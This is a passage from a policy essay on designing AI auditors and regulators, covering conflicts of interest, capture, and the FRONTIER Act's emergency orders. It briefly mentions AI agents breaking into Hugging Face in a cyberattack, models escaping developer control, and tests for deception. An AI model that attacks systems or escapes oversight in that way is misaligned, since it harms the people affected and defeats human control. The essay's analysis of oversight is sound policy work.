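The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a better-paid auditor could still take side payments if there were no rechecks, and rechecks would do less if a reputation for leniency still won new clients. They also found signs, outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

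Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in 2015 and began to require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. When Duflo and colleagues published the trial, they knew of no government that had fundamentally changed the incentives of private auditors, despite repeated calls to do so.

### Rating agencies and the 737 MAX

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the credit rating agencies that grade those bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to many securities built from risky mortgages, which then collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that connect such errors to the agencies' business interests. Griffin and Tang found that the staff who monitored existing securities at one agency judged them more accurately than the staff who rated new ones and dealt with the business side. Strobl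 and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed most for companies that seemed likely to bring the issuer-paid agency more work.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee if it disliked the rating, but it could still take its next bond to a different agency.

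At Boeing, the checkers were even closer to the company because they were its employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on them for much of the work of certifying a new flight-control system on the 737 MAX. A single faulty sensor could make the system push the plane's nose down, and the system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation later found cases in which employees acting for the regulator knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on.

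The regulator had a sensible reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the regulator's own staff. An AI auditor could end up in the same position if it lacked the computing power or access to run its own tests. It would then have to rely on the developer's results, and would in effect be certifying that the developer had checked itself.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices the American brokerage firms that fund it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026.

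Hassabis's standards body would classify a model as frontier-class if it scored above a threshold on benchmarks the body chose. Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would write its early tests in consultation with developers, then build its own secret tests so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

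Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power. He wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A week later, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the idea had quickly gained support. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also favoured outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous models (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

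Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The law professor Stavros Gadinis writes in Fortune that the Treasury's body would report to a Treasury official. It could therefore face pressure both from the industry that would fund it and from the official whose approval it would need.

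Industry funding is less dangerous here than in Gujarat's old system or at the rating agencies, because a single body would test every frontier model and a developer could not look for a more lenient one. Voluntary payments would still leave the body open to pressure. If it cost $300 million a year and six developers split that equally, one developer angry about a verdict could take away $50 million by leaving. A law could prevent this by making the payments compulsory and fixing the amounts several years ahead.

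Control of the board is a harder problem. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes remaining worries about "composition drift". Public members can acquire conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities then move away from the public's even though the number of seats on each side stays the same. Hassabis would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI but does not say who should hold a majority.

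Once a model had to pass the board's tests, developers would have good reason to want control of the board. It could keep a competitor's product off the American market, and several developers would be funding it. Hassabis's plan could also apply to foreign models and to models that anyone can download, which compete with the paid products of the companies likely to provide most of the money. A test that downloadable models tend to fail might reflect a real danger, since users can remove their safeguards. But it would also protect those companies' sales, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason had persuaded the board.

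The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that access to every developer's unreleased models would also make the body one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. FINRA's experience offers no guidance on this risk, because its examinations have never produced information that was itself a national-security asset.

To limit the industry's influence, the article recommends separating the work of defining a safe model from the work of testing one, and funding each separately. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money would reach the people who write the definitions. This division is sensible because a biased definition affects every later test, not just the result for one model. But if the government funded the definitions, politicians would have a say over the budget, and if charities did, donors would.

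### The accounting model

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants neither the AI companies nor the president to control the standards. He argues that nearly every federal agency now answers to the White House, so a new AI regulator would too. Developers already write safety frameworks, publish test results and let some outsiders in, but he thinks they lack a common written standard and auditors to check that each company meets it.

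He takes the design from accounting, which reached it in stages. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his word, a "club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no say over the standards it wrote. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

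The veto is a clever compromise because public officials can keep an obvious industry representative off the board, but they cannot order its members to treat a company leniently or to punish one.

This history is also evidence against the idea that an industry can build such a body without government. The club reformed because a public regulator refused to accept its work. An AI standards board would need someone with similar leverage, such as a government that refuses to buy models from developers that fail an audit, or insurers that refuse to cover those developers. Accounting standards also took almost three decades to become independent of the industry, while AI developers' products change within months.

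Good standards don't guarantee honest auditors either. The United States had had its own independent accounting standards board for almost 30 years when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

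### Licensed private regulators

Another group of proposals would have several private bodies compete. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) begins with two weaknesses in current AI policy: governments lack the technical skill to turn their aims into detailed requirements, and when they leave the details to industry, private companies make choices about values that voters should make.

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators would apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieved that result. Every company in the field would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would lead regulators to invent better tools, for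 example software that continuously samples a bank's transactions for signs that its AI is failing.

Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the customers in such a market. He and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed. They accept that it won't suit every situation. The obvious danger is that regulators would compete to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and withdrawing licences.

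The way the government pays private regulators could strengthen or weaken oversight. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of paying them. In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. AI companies see this choice, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Some do so only if they see that the regulator could detect unsafe development.

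Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can discourage them from testing. Suppose good testing costs a regulator 4, catches 60% of unsafe companies and earns a bounty of 10 each time (all these figures are invented). If a company is unsafe, the regulator can expect to earn 6, which more than covers the cost. But a company that sees good testing may decide to behave, and the regulator then catches nobody and loses 4, whereas it would have lost nothing by not testing. Regulators therefore learn not to test, and companies find that they can cut corners.

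Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With a payment of 10, the good regulator now keeps 6 even when every company behaves safely. A careless regulator keeps the full 10 unless the government notices a miss, so being careless is less profitable only if the government notices more than 40% of the misses.

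The scheme therefore needs a government that can spot dangerous models on its own, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. For the worst risks, a government that relied on accidents to reveal a regulator's mistakes would find out too late. Their model also matches each company with a regulator and doesn't let companies shop around for a lenient one. It is useful for choosing how to pay regulators who are honest though self-interested, but it doesn't show that a real market would keep them honest.

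In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that developers could volunteer for oversight by one of several government-authorised private bodies. If the body certified that a developer met a high standard of care, the developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing its models. Ball wants the bodies to assess whole companies rather than individual models because developers now change their models almost weekly.

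Legal protection could persuade developers to accept checks that the law doesn't require. But if certification spared a developer $500 million in expected damages, the developer would have a strong incentive to choose the least demanding certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, including government oversight of the certifiers.

Having several private bodies makes political capture harder and industry capture easier. A minister who wanted to deny a company its certificate would have to influence all of them, because the company could turn to any that remained honest. But a developer that wanted an easy pass would need only one lenient body.

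### California's verifiers

California has enacted a milder version of private verification. SB 813, as introduced in February 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. Legislators rewrote it several times before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

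The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but developers do not have to hire one. If somebody sues a developer, an audit can count as evidence but does not settle the case, so a developer gets much less from it than from a certificate under Ball's plan. The California Senate calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

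The law only partly addresses the conflict of interest. A developer may pay a verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the verdict. The verifier must also be free of the developer's control and report changes in its funding every year. But a developer can still pay this year's verifier in full, whatever it finds, and hire a different one next year. Cuomo's agreement with the rating agencies had a similar limitation.

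A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state law, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the enacted version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer can wait until the audit ends. The law also bars audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

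### The deadline of 31 December

Frontier developers will hire auditors well before any of these rules apply. The September accord set no dates for the companies' promises, so the SI Force negotiated some.

Stan reports that by 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, set up an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. No date is set for an auditor to finish its work.

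The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they must have their own standards in place. A careful auditor could use that month to tell a company that its draft standards are too weak. But if the auditor's contract covers only compliance with those standards, a company could set itself easy standards and still get a good report. The deadline would achieve more if the companies also had to publish the auditors' contracts, including what questions each auditor may ask and what access it will get.

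Auditors also face a technical problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Accountants can agree on how to count a company's cash, but two honest AI auditors might reach different verdicts on the same model. That possibility makes a dishonest verdict easier to defend.

Congress is considering whether to keep private auditors in this role. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, two of the bills before it in December, would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use or release them, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for business, but a president could pressure them much more easily.

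### How independent are today's evaluators?

The people best placed to audit frontier models mostly work for a small group of non-profits. Twelve of these non-profits belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter in autumn 2026 on how "embedded evaluators" should work inside AI companies. Their role would resemble that of the resident inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants. One of the letter's conditions is that companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".

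The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman believes the Forum's own members fail that test. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced their funding and staff. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators, and that many of these charities are connected to effective altruism, a movement that treats advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. People also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI programme at one such charity. A board member of METR had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce.

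Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the companies' inspectors. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tells staff to write down any potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR itself and thinks many outsiders would.

Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to reply that some of the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees of AI companies have sold theirs. Those facts would weaken the charge, because a person with no shares gains nothing directly from a lenient report. He answers that he objects to the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend. METR has a partial defence, since its policy includes a test of how a conflict would look to outsiders, but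 METR's own staff apply that test.

His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that they have changed a verdict. They could bias verdicts in either direction. A donor with a stake in an AI company might prefer mild reports, but a charity that fears human extinction might prefer alarming ones, and an evaluator that depends on it could be tempted to exaggerate. An evaluator with several kinds of funder would be less exposed to either pressure. It could also try to recruit some staff from outside this network.

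Bak-Coleman's oil comparison is strongest as an argument about trust. If an evaluator cleared a model that later caused a disaster, the public would look at who had paid for the evaluation. Even an honest evaluator with industry ties would struggle to prove that those ties hadn't affected its findings, unless someone else had repeated its tests.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

The schemes differ most in who selects the checker and in what a developer stands to lose.

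| Scheme | Who selects the checker | What a company loses if it fails or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Possible fines, closure or loss of water and electricity |
| Hassabis's standards body | No choice, since one body tests every frontier model | Nothing at first, later access to the US market |
| Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators | The company, from a licensed list | Whatever penalties its regulator imposes |
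| Ball's plan | The company, from authorised bodies | Protection from some lawsuits |
| California's verifiers | The company | Useful evidence in a lawsuit |
| SI Force deadline | The company | Nothing specified |

The Gujarat system could be adapted to AI without a new regulator. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could draw each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, leaving out any with a conflict of interest. A second team would then repeat some of the auditor's tests without warning. If it repeated a random fifth of the tests, an auditor who had falsified five results would have about a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked.

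The rechecks would have to work differently from those in Gujarat, where an engineer could measure the same chimney and compare two numbers. If a second team failed to find a flaw in a model, that would not prove the flaw was absent. But the team could show that the first auditor had never run a test it reported, or had missed a weakness that a competent team finds within a day. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same access as the first auditor, so each developer would have to preserve what it had shown that auditor.

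Random assignment would also be harder with so few qualified auditors. If only four firms could do the work and two had recently been paid by the company, the draw would be between the other two. The fund could pay for training and computing time to help new auditors get started. It should also pay enough for a proper audit. Gujarat's regulator could have seen from the prices alone that something was wrong, because audits were selling for less than the measurements cost.

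## Which legal limits allow a strong body while making it harder to misuse?

An auditor can warn that a model is dangerous, but if the company's leaders want to release it anyway, only a government can legally stop them. The law that grants this power can also restrict it, by setting who holds it, what they have to prove and how long an order lasts. Some restrictions make a body harder to subvert, and others reduce what an outsider would gain by controlling it. Most of them also make the body slower or weaker, and one with too many restrictions is as easy to ignore as an advisory panel.

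### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, Congress shielded regulators from presidents by creating independent commissions. Their members serve fixed terms that end in different years, and the law lets the president dismiss them only for stated causes. For the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, the causes are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935, in Humphrey's Executor v. United States.

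In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without alleging any of these causes, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter ended removal protection for most federal agencies. Congress could still create an AI commission with staggered terms and seats for both parties, but a new president could dismiss every member in the first week.

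The Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection against dismissal without cause in Trump v. Cook. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. An AI commission probably couldn't claim the same exception. In an earlier order, the Court described the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body in the tradition of the country's first national banks, and a new AI regulator would have no such history. Congress could try giving the Federal Reserve authority over AI, but the central bank has no particular knowledge of frontier models, and a court might decide that the exception covers only its work on money and banking.

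Removal protection slowed political capture, because a president had to wait for members' terms to end, but it didn't stop companies from influencing members, and it kept captured members in office. Without it, a well-meaning president can more easily remove members who serve the industry, but any other president can quickly take over an honest regulator. States and other countries can still protect their own regulators, since the ruling concerns federal agencies.

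The three main AI bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department the power to block models. The president has always been able to fire the commerce secretary, so the bills' limits on that power have to work even if the official who signs the order takes instructions from the White House.

### One order, from trigger to expiry

The most detailed of these bills is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Most of it requires developers to disclose information, but it also contains an emergency power, which the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as "a big stick". The bill sets out this power in enough detail to trace how a single order would work.

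The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

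Suppose a private verification organisation, which the largest developers would have to hire, finds that a model on public release could help a novice to spread a pathogen. The order would then go through these steps:

1. The verifier refers the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of its finding.
2. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary can skip this step but has to explain why in writing.
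3. On day 0, the secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It describes the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. It can suspend the model completely or restrict only certain uses or users. Each violation costs up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate one can lead to ten years in prison.
4. By day 3, committees in both houses of Congress receive a copy.
5. By day 10, the developer has to decide whether to ask for a hearing. If it does, the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
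6. By day 40, the secretary decides the result of that hearing.
7. On day 45, the provisional order expires, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order that includes a full written finding. If the secretary decides the hearing early, the provisional order expires seven days after the decision.
8. A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on day 44 would expire on day 134. The secretary must publish it, and the developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.
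9. The secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The developer can also ask the secretary to lift the order at any time, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. If the danger has passed, the secretary must lift the order.

This process is much fairer than the one the government used in June, when it withdrew two models through a private letter with no stated reasons or end date. The government can still act within hours, because nearly all the limits apply after the order takes effect.

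### Where the order could still go wrong

The weakest point is the first 45 days. No court can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore delay a competitor's launch for six weeks, then let the order expire without ever defending it before a judge. The June directive, which lasted 18 days, would have fallen entirely within this period.

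The public might not hear of such an order either. The bill requires the secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders that simply expire. Congress would know, and opposition members on the relevant committees could object publicly. Reporting to the legislature takes almost no time, so it is one of the least burdensome limits available, but it works only if members care enough to act. Congress also can't end the order without passing a new law.

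The hearing gives the developer access to the evidence, but the secretary or someone the secretary picks would be the judge. The bill puts the burden of proof on the government without specifying how strong "adequate" evidence has to be. A court would later consider only whether the final order was reasonable and lawful, so a biased secretary with a plausible technical report would probably win.

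What the government must prove matters more than the standard of proof. Suppose experts think a model has a 20% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the secretary had to show that the attack would probably happen, the government would lose, even though the expected toll is 2,000 deaths. The FRONTIER Act requires proof of a foreseeable and material risk, so it may allow an order here. That wording protects the public better but also makes it easier to justify an order based on a false alarm.

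Requiring the use of published tests could make such alarms harder to invent. If the secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. But if the secretary hasn't published any, the order doesn't have to include an assessment. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publishing the methods, while allowing the details of dangerous tests to be kept secret.

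The July text also makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued on that ground. An official with a different motive could still cite another ground, such as foreign espionage or a supplier's reliability. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, which is hard to show if the government gives no reasons.

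All these limits restrain a secretary who is too eager to act, but they don't address one who refuses to act. A verifier must refer an imminent danger, but the secretary can ignore the referral, and the section on emergency orders doesn't require an explanation for doing nothing. A company that had captured the department would only need the secretary to do nothing. A simple remedy would be to require the secretary to give Congress written reasons for rejecting a referral, by the same three-day deadline that applies to orders.

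### What expiry and a narrow trigger cost

An expiry date on the body's orders reduces the value of controlling it. If keeping a model off the market is worth $5 million a day to a competitor, a 45-day order is worth $225 million and a two-year ban about $3.65 billion. Unlimited renewals weaken this protection, but each one requires the secretary to sign a new statement of facts that a court can examine.

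Expiry also favours developers that can wait. A developer facing a 90-day order might do little to repair its model if it expected the secretary to be busy or out of office when the order came up for renewal. To renew the order, the government has to repeat its work every three months, using staff who could be working on other models. If the danger comes from weights that have already been released, the order's length hardly matters because other people have copies.

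A narrow trigger, by contrast, can keep an honest official from acting at all. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents includes cyberattacks like this one, with little human oversight. But none of the incidents that developers disclosed that summer appears to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Politico reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If the commerce secretary had argued that the same agents might do far worse next time, OpenAI could have replied that a possible future attack was not "present or impending".

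Lowering the threshold to $100 million would catch more such cases, but it would also give the secretary power over many more models. A better remedy might be a weaker power that could be used in more cases, such as an order to disconnect a model from the internet for a week, because an outsider would gain less by misusing it.

### Separate bodies for separate tasks

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied whether a government should divide a regulator in two. In their model, each regulator learns a different part of what a company wants to hide. The division helps only if the regulators are corruptible. It helps then because neither regulator can promise the company that its secret is safe.

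Suppose a developer would pay 100 to hide a dangerous flaw, and two institutes examine different parts of its model. If there is an even chance that the second institute will expose the flaw, the first institute's silence is worth only 50 to the developer. Weaker incentives are then enough to keep the first institute's staff from taking a bribe. This works only if the two institutes don't coordinate, a strong assumption in a field where evaluators often know one another and have worked for the same organisations.

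AI oversight divides naturally into writing safety standards, testing models and punishing violations. If separate bodies do these jobs, testers can't waive a penalty in exchange for a bribe, and enforcers can't invent test results. But each extra body needs scarce experts, and the bodies have to pass files to each other while a model is on sale. Each can also blame the others if something goes wrong.

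The FRONTIER Act separates these tasks less than it seems to. Private organisations would assess developers, an under secretary for AI security would write rules and license those organisations, and the commerce secretary would issue emergency orders. But the secretary would appoint the under secretary, who could revoke an organisation's licence. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before making a finding but could ignore the advice. A White House that controlled the secretary could therefore put pressure on every part of the system.

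Giving two bodies the same power is more dangerous than giving them different tasks. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against an AI system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). If Congress instead let the Homeland Security and Commerce departments each halt models on its own, someone who wanted to stop a competitor would need influence over only one of them.

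Requiring both departments to sign each order would solve that problem but create another, because a developer would have to capture only one of them to prevent every order. The two rules could apply at different times. One official could issue a short emergency order, which would continue only if a second body agreed. This would keep the first response fast and make a long block harder to misuse.

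### Giving outsiders a formal role

In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed making a public-interest group a third party to regulation, alongside the regulator and the company. The group would have three rights: to see all the information the regulator has, to take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and to take the company to court on the same terms as the regulator. A captured regulator could no longer quietly drop a case, because the group would know about it and could sue the company itself. A trade union's safety representative in a factory has a similar role.

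Companies would then try to capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete to replace it, so that a group that became too friendly with the industry would lose its position. They also wanted to preserve the cooperation that makes regulation work, since a regulator that trusts a company can often get a problem fixed without a lawsuit. A group that rejects every compromise could destroy that trust.

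Access to information is the main obstacle for AI. A group with all the government's evidence might see classified reports on biological weapons or a developer's most valuable secrets. The government could require security clearances, but it would then be choosing its own critics. A more modest version would give cleared outsiders the evidence on one disputed model and let them file an opinion with the court. That would help little during a six-week order that no court can review.

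The July version of the FRONTIER Act doesn't give private groups such a role, but it gives part of that role to state attorneys general. Those who opt in would receive the verifiers' reports on developers, could object to excessive redactions and could sue companies for breaking the verification rules. They wouldn't have a seat in negotiations. Most of them are elected, and no president can dismiss them.

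If a state and the US attorney general sue over the same violations, the state's case has to pause until the federal one ends. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could sue it first and settle for a small sum, which might leave the state unable to continue. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to the settlement in court.

### Parallel state powers

State laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois provide another kind of protection, because a state can keep checking developers when federal officials have stopped. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements its law will affect AI policy across the country and abroad. A company that had captured the Commerce Department would still have to deal with California officials, as OpenAI found when the state sued it in November.

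The July bill would have removed much of this protection by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. Supporters wanted one national standard. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, contrasted the bill's uniform rules with a patchwork of state ones.

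Uniform rules are cheaper to follow, and requiring a different incident form in each of the 50 states would not improve safety. But a national standard with no state backup makes the federal regulator a more valuable target for capture, because whoever controls it controls the rules for the whole country. If states have parallel powers, however, a state may protect a large local employer, or an ambitious attorney general may sue a famous company for publicity. States also can't easily judge evidence that the federal government has classified.

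The revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, and neither would the two rival bills in Congress. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The bill keeps private verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original bill with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new one. Giving up federal control over state rules may have lost the bill its most important Republican supporter, at least for now.

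### How much discretion should officials keep?

Fixed rules about whom officials inspect could make a body harder to misuse. An official who has to inspect every company equally can't harass one that the president dislikes or spare one that has offered the official a job. But an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that such a rule can have drawbacks.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment with a state pollution regulator and a sample of 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, but had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants improved their compliance only slightly.

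The extra inspections were assigned at random and mostly went to the wrong plants. Officials already concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The researchers used the results to model how the regulator chose its targets, and concluded from the model that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

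The officials in the study evidently used their discretion well on average, but a captured body could use the same discretion to avoid scrutinizing its friends. Drawing some targets at random would limit this risk. Suppose an AI institute can run 20 evaluations a year, and targets picked by officials keep their threefold advantage over random ones. Picking all 20 would do as much good as 60 random evaluations, while picking 15 and drawing five at random would do as much good as 50. The institute would lose a sixth of its effect, but no developer could be sure that friendly officials would leave it alone.

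The FRONTIER Act also combines rules and discretion. The under secretary could demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, but the secretary would have to meet fixed conditions before blocking a model. It seems right to give officials more freedom to order assessments than to block models, because a needless assessment wastes some money and staff time, while a needless block can cost a company most of its sales.

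One of the bill's fixed rules is likely to become outdated. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and the under secretary can raise that number but not lower it. This prevents officials from extending their power to small companies. But if developers learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the law would not cover it, and only Congress could change that.

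### Four ways to write the power

Two other bills and a draft by Anthropic make different choices about who decides and what happens if nobody decides.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses developers or models | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Registered private evaluators |
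| Who can block a model | Commerce secretary | Government, by withholding approval | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| What a model needs before release | No approval | Approval | To meet government safety standards | No approval |
| Stronger state laws | Revised bill keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them | Overrides some |
| Status in early December 2026 | July bill sent to committees, revised version announced in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Unpublished until a leak, under revision |

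None of these proposals is law. The July FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, then pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

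The MONITOR Act's approval requirement changes what happens when a regulator fails to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers can release models unless the secretary acts, so a company benefits if the department is captured, understaffed or inattentive. Under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until officials approve it. Developers would then want the regulator to have enough staff, but a minister could punish one of them by delaying its application. A firm deadline would limit that abuse, but the law would also have to set what happens when the deadline passes. Automatic approval would again let companies benefit from a weak regulator, while automatic refusal would still let a minister block a developer by doing nothing.

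The draft SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a minimum level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. These decisions involve much more judgement than deciding whether an attack is imminent, so control of CAISI would be worth more to anyone seeking to misuse it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the bill's outline, promises due process and says emergency authority would apply to a "serious and immediate danger". The broader powers over development need limits written at least as carefully as those on emergency orders.

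Anthropic's draft gives the strongest protection against a misused order. It would allow a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Evaluators would report such a risk within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge. Bot Mutiny adds that the draft would bar any other department or official from suspending a model, which seems to go further than the similar clause in the FRONTIER Act.

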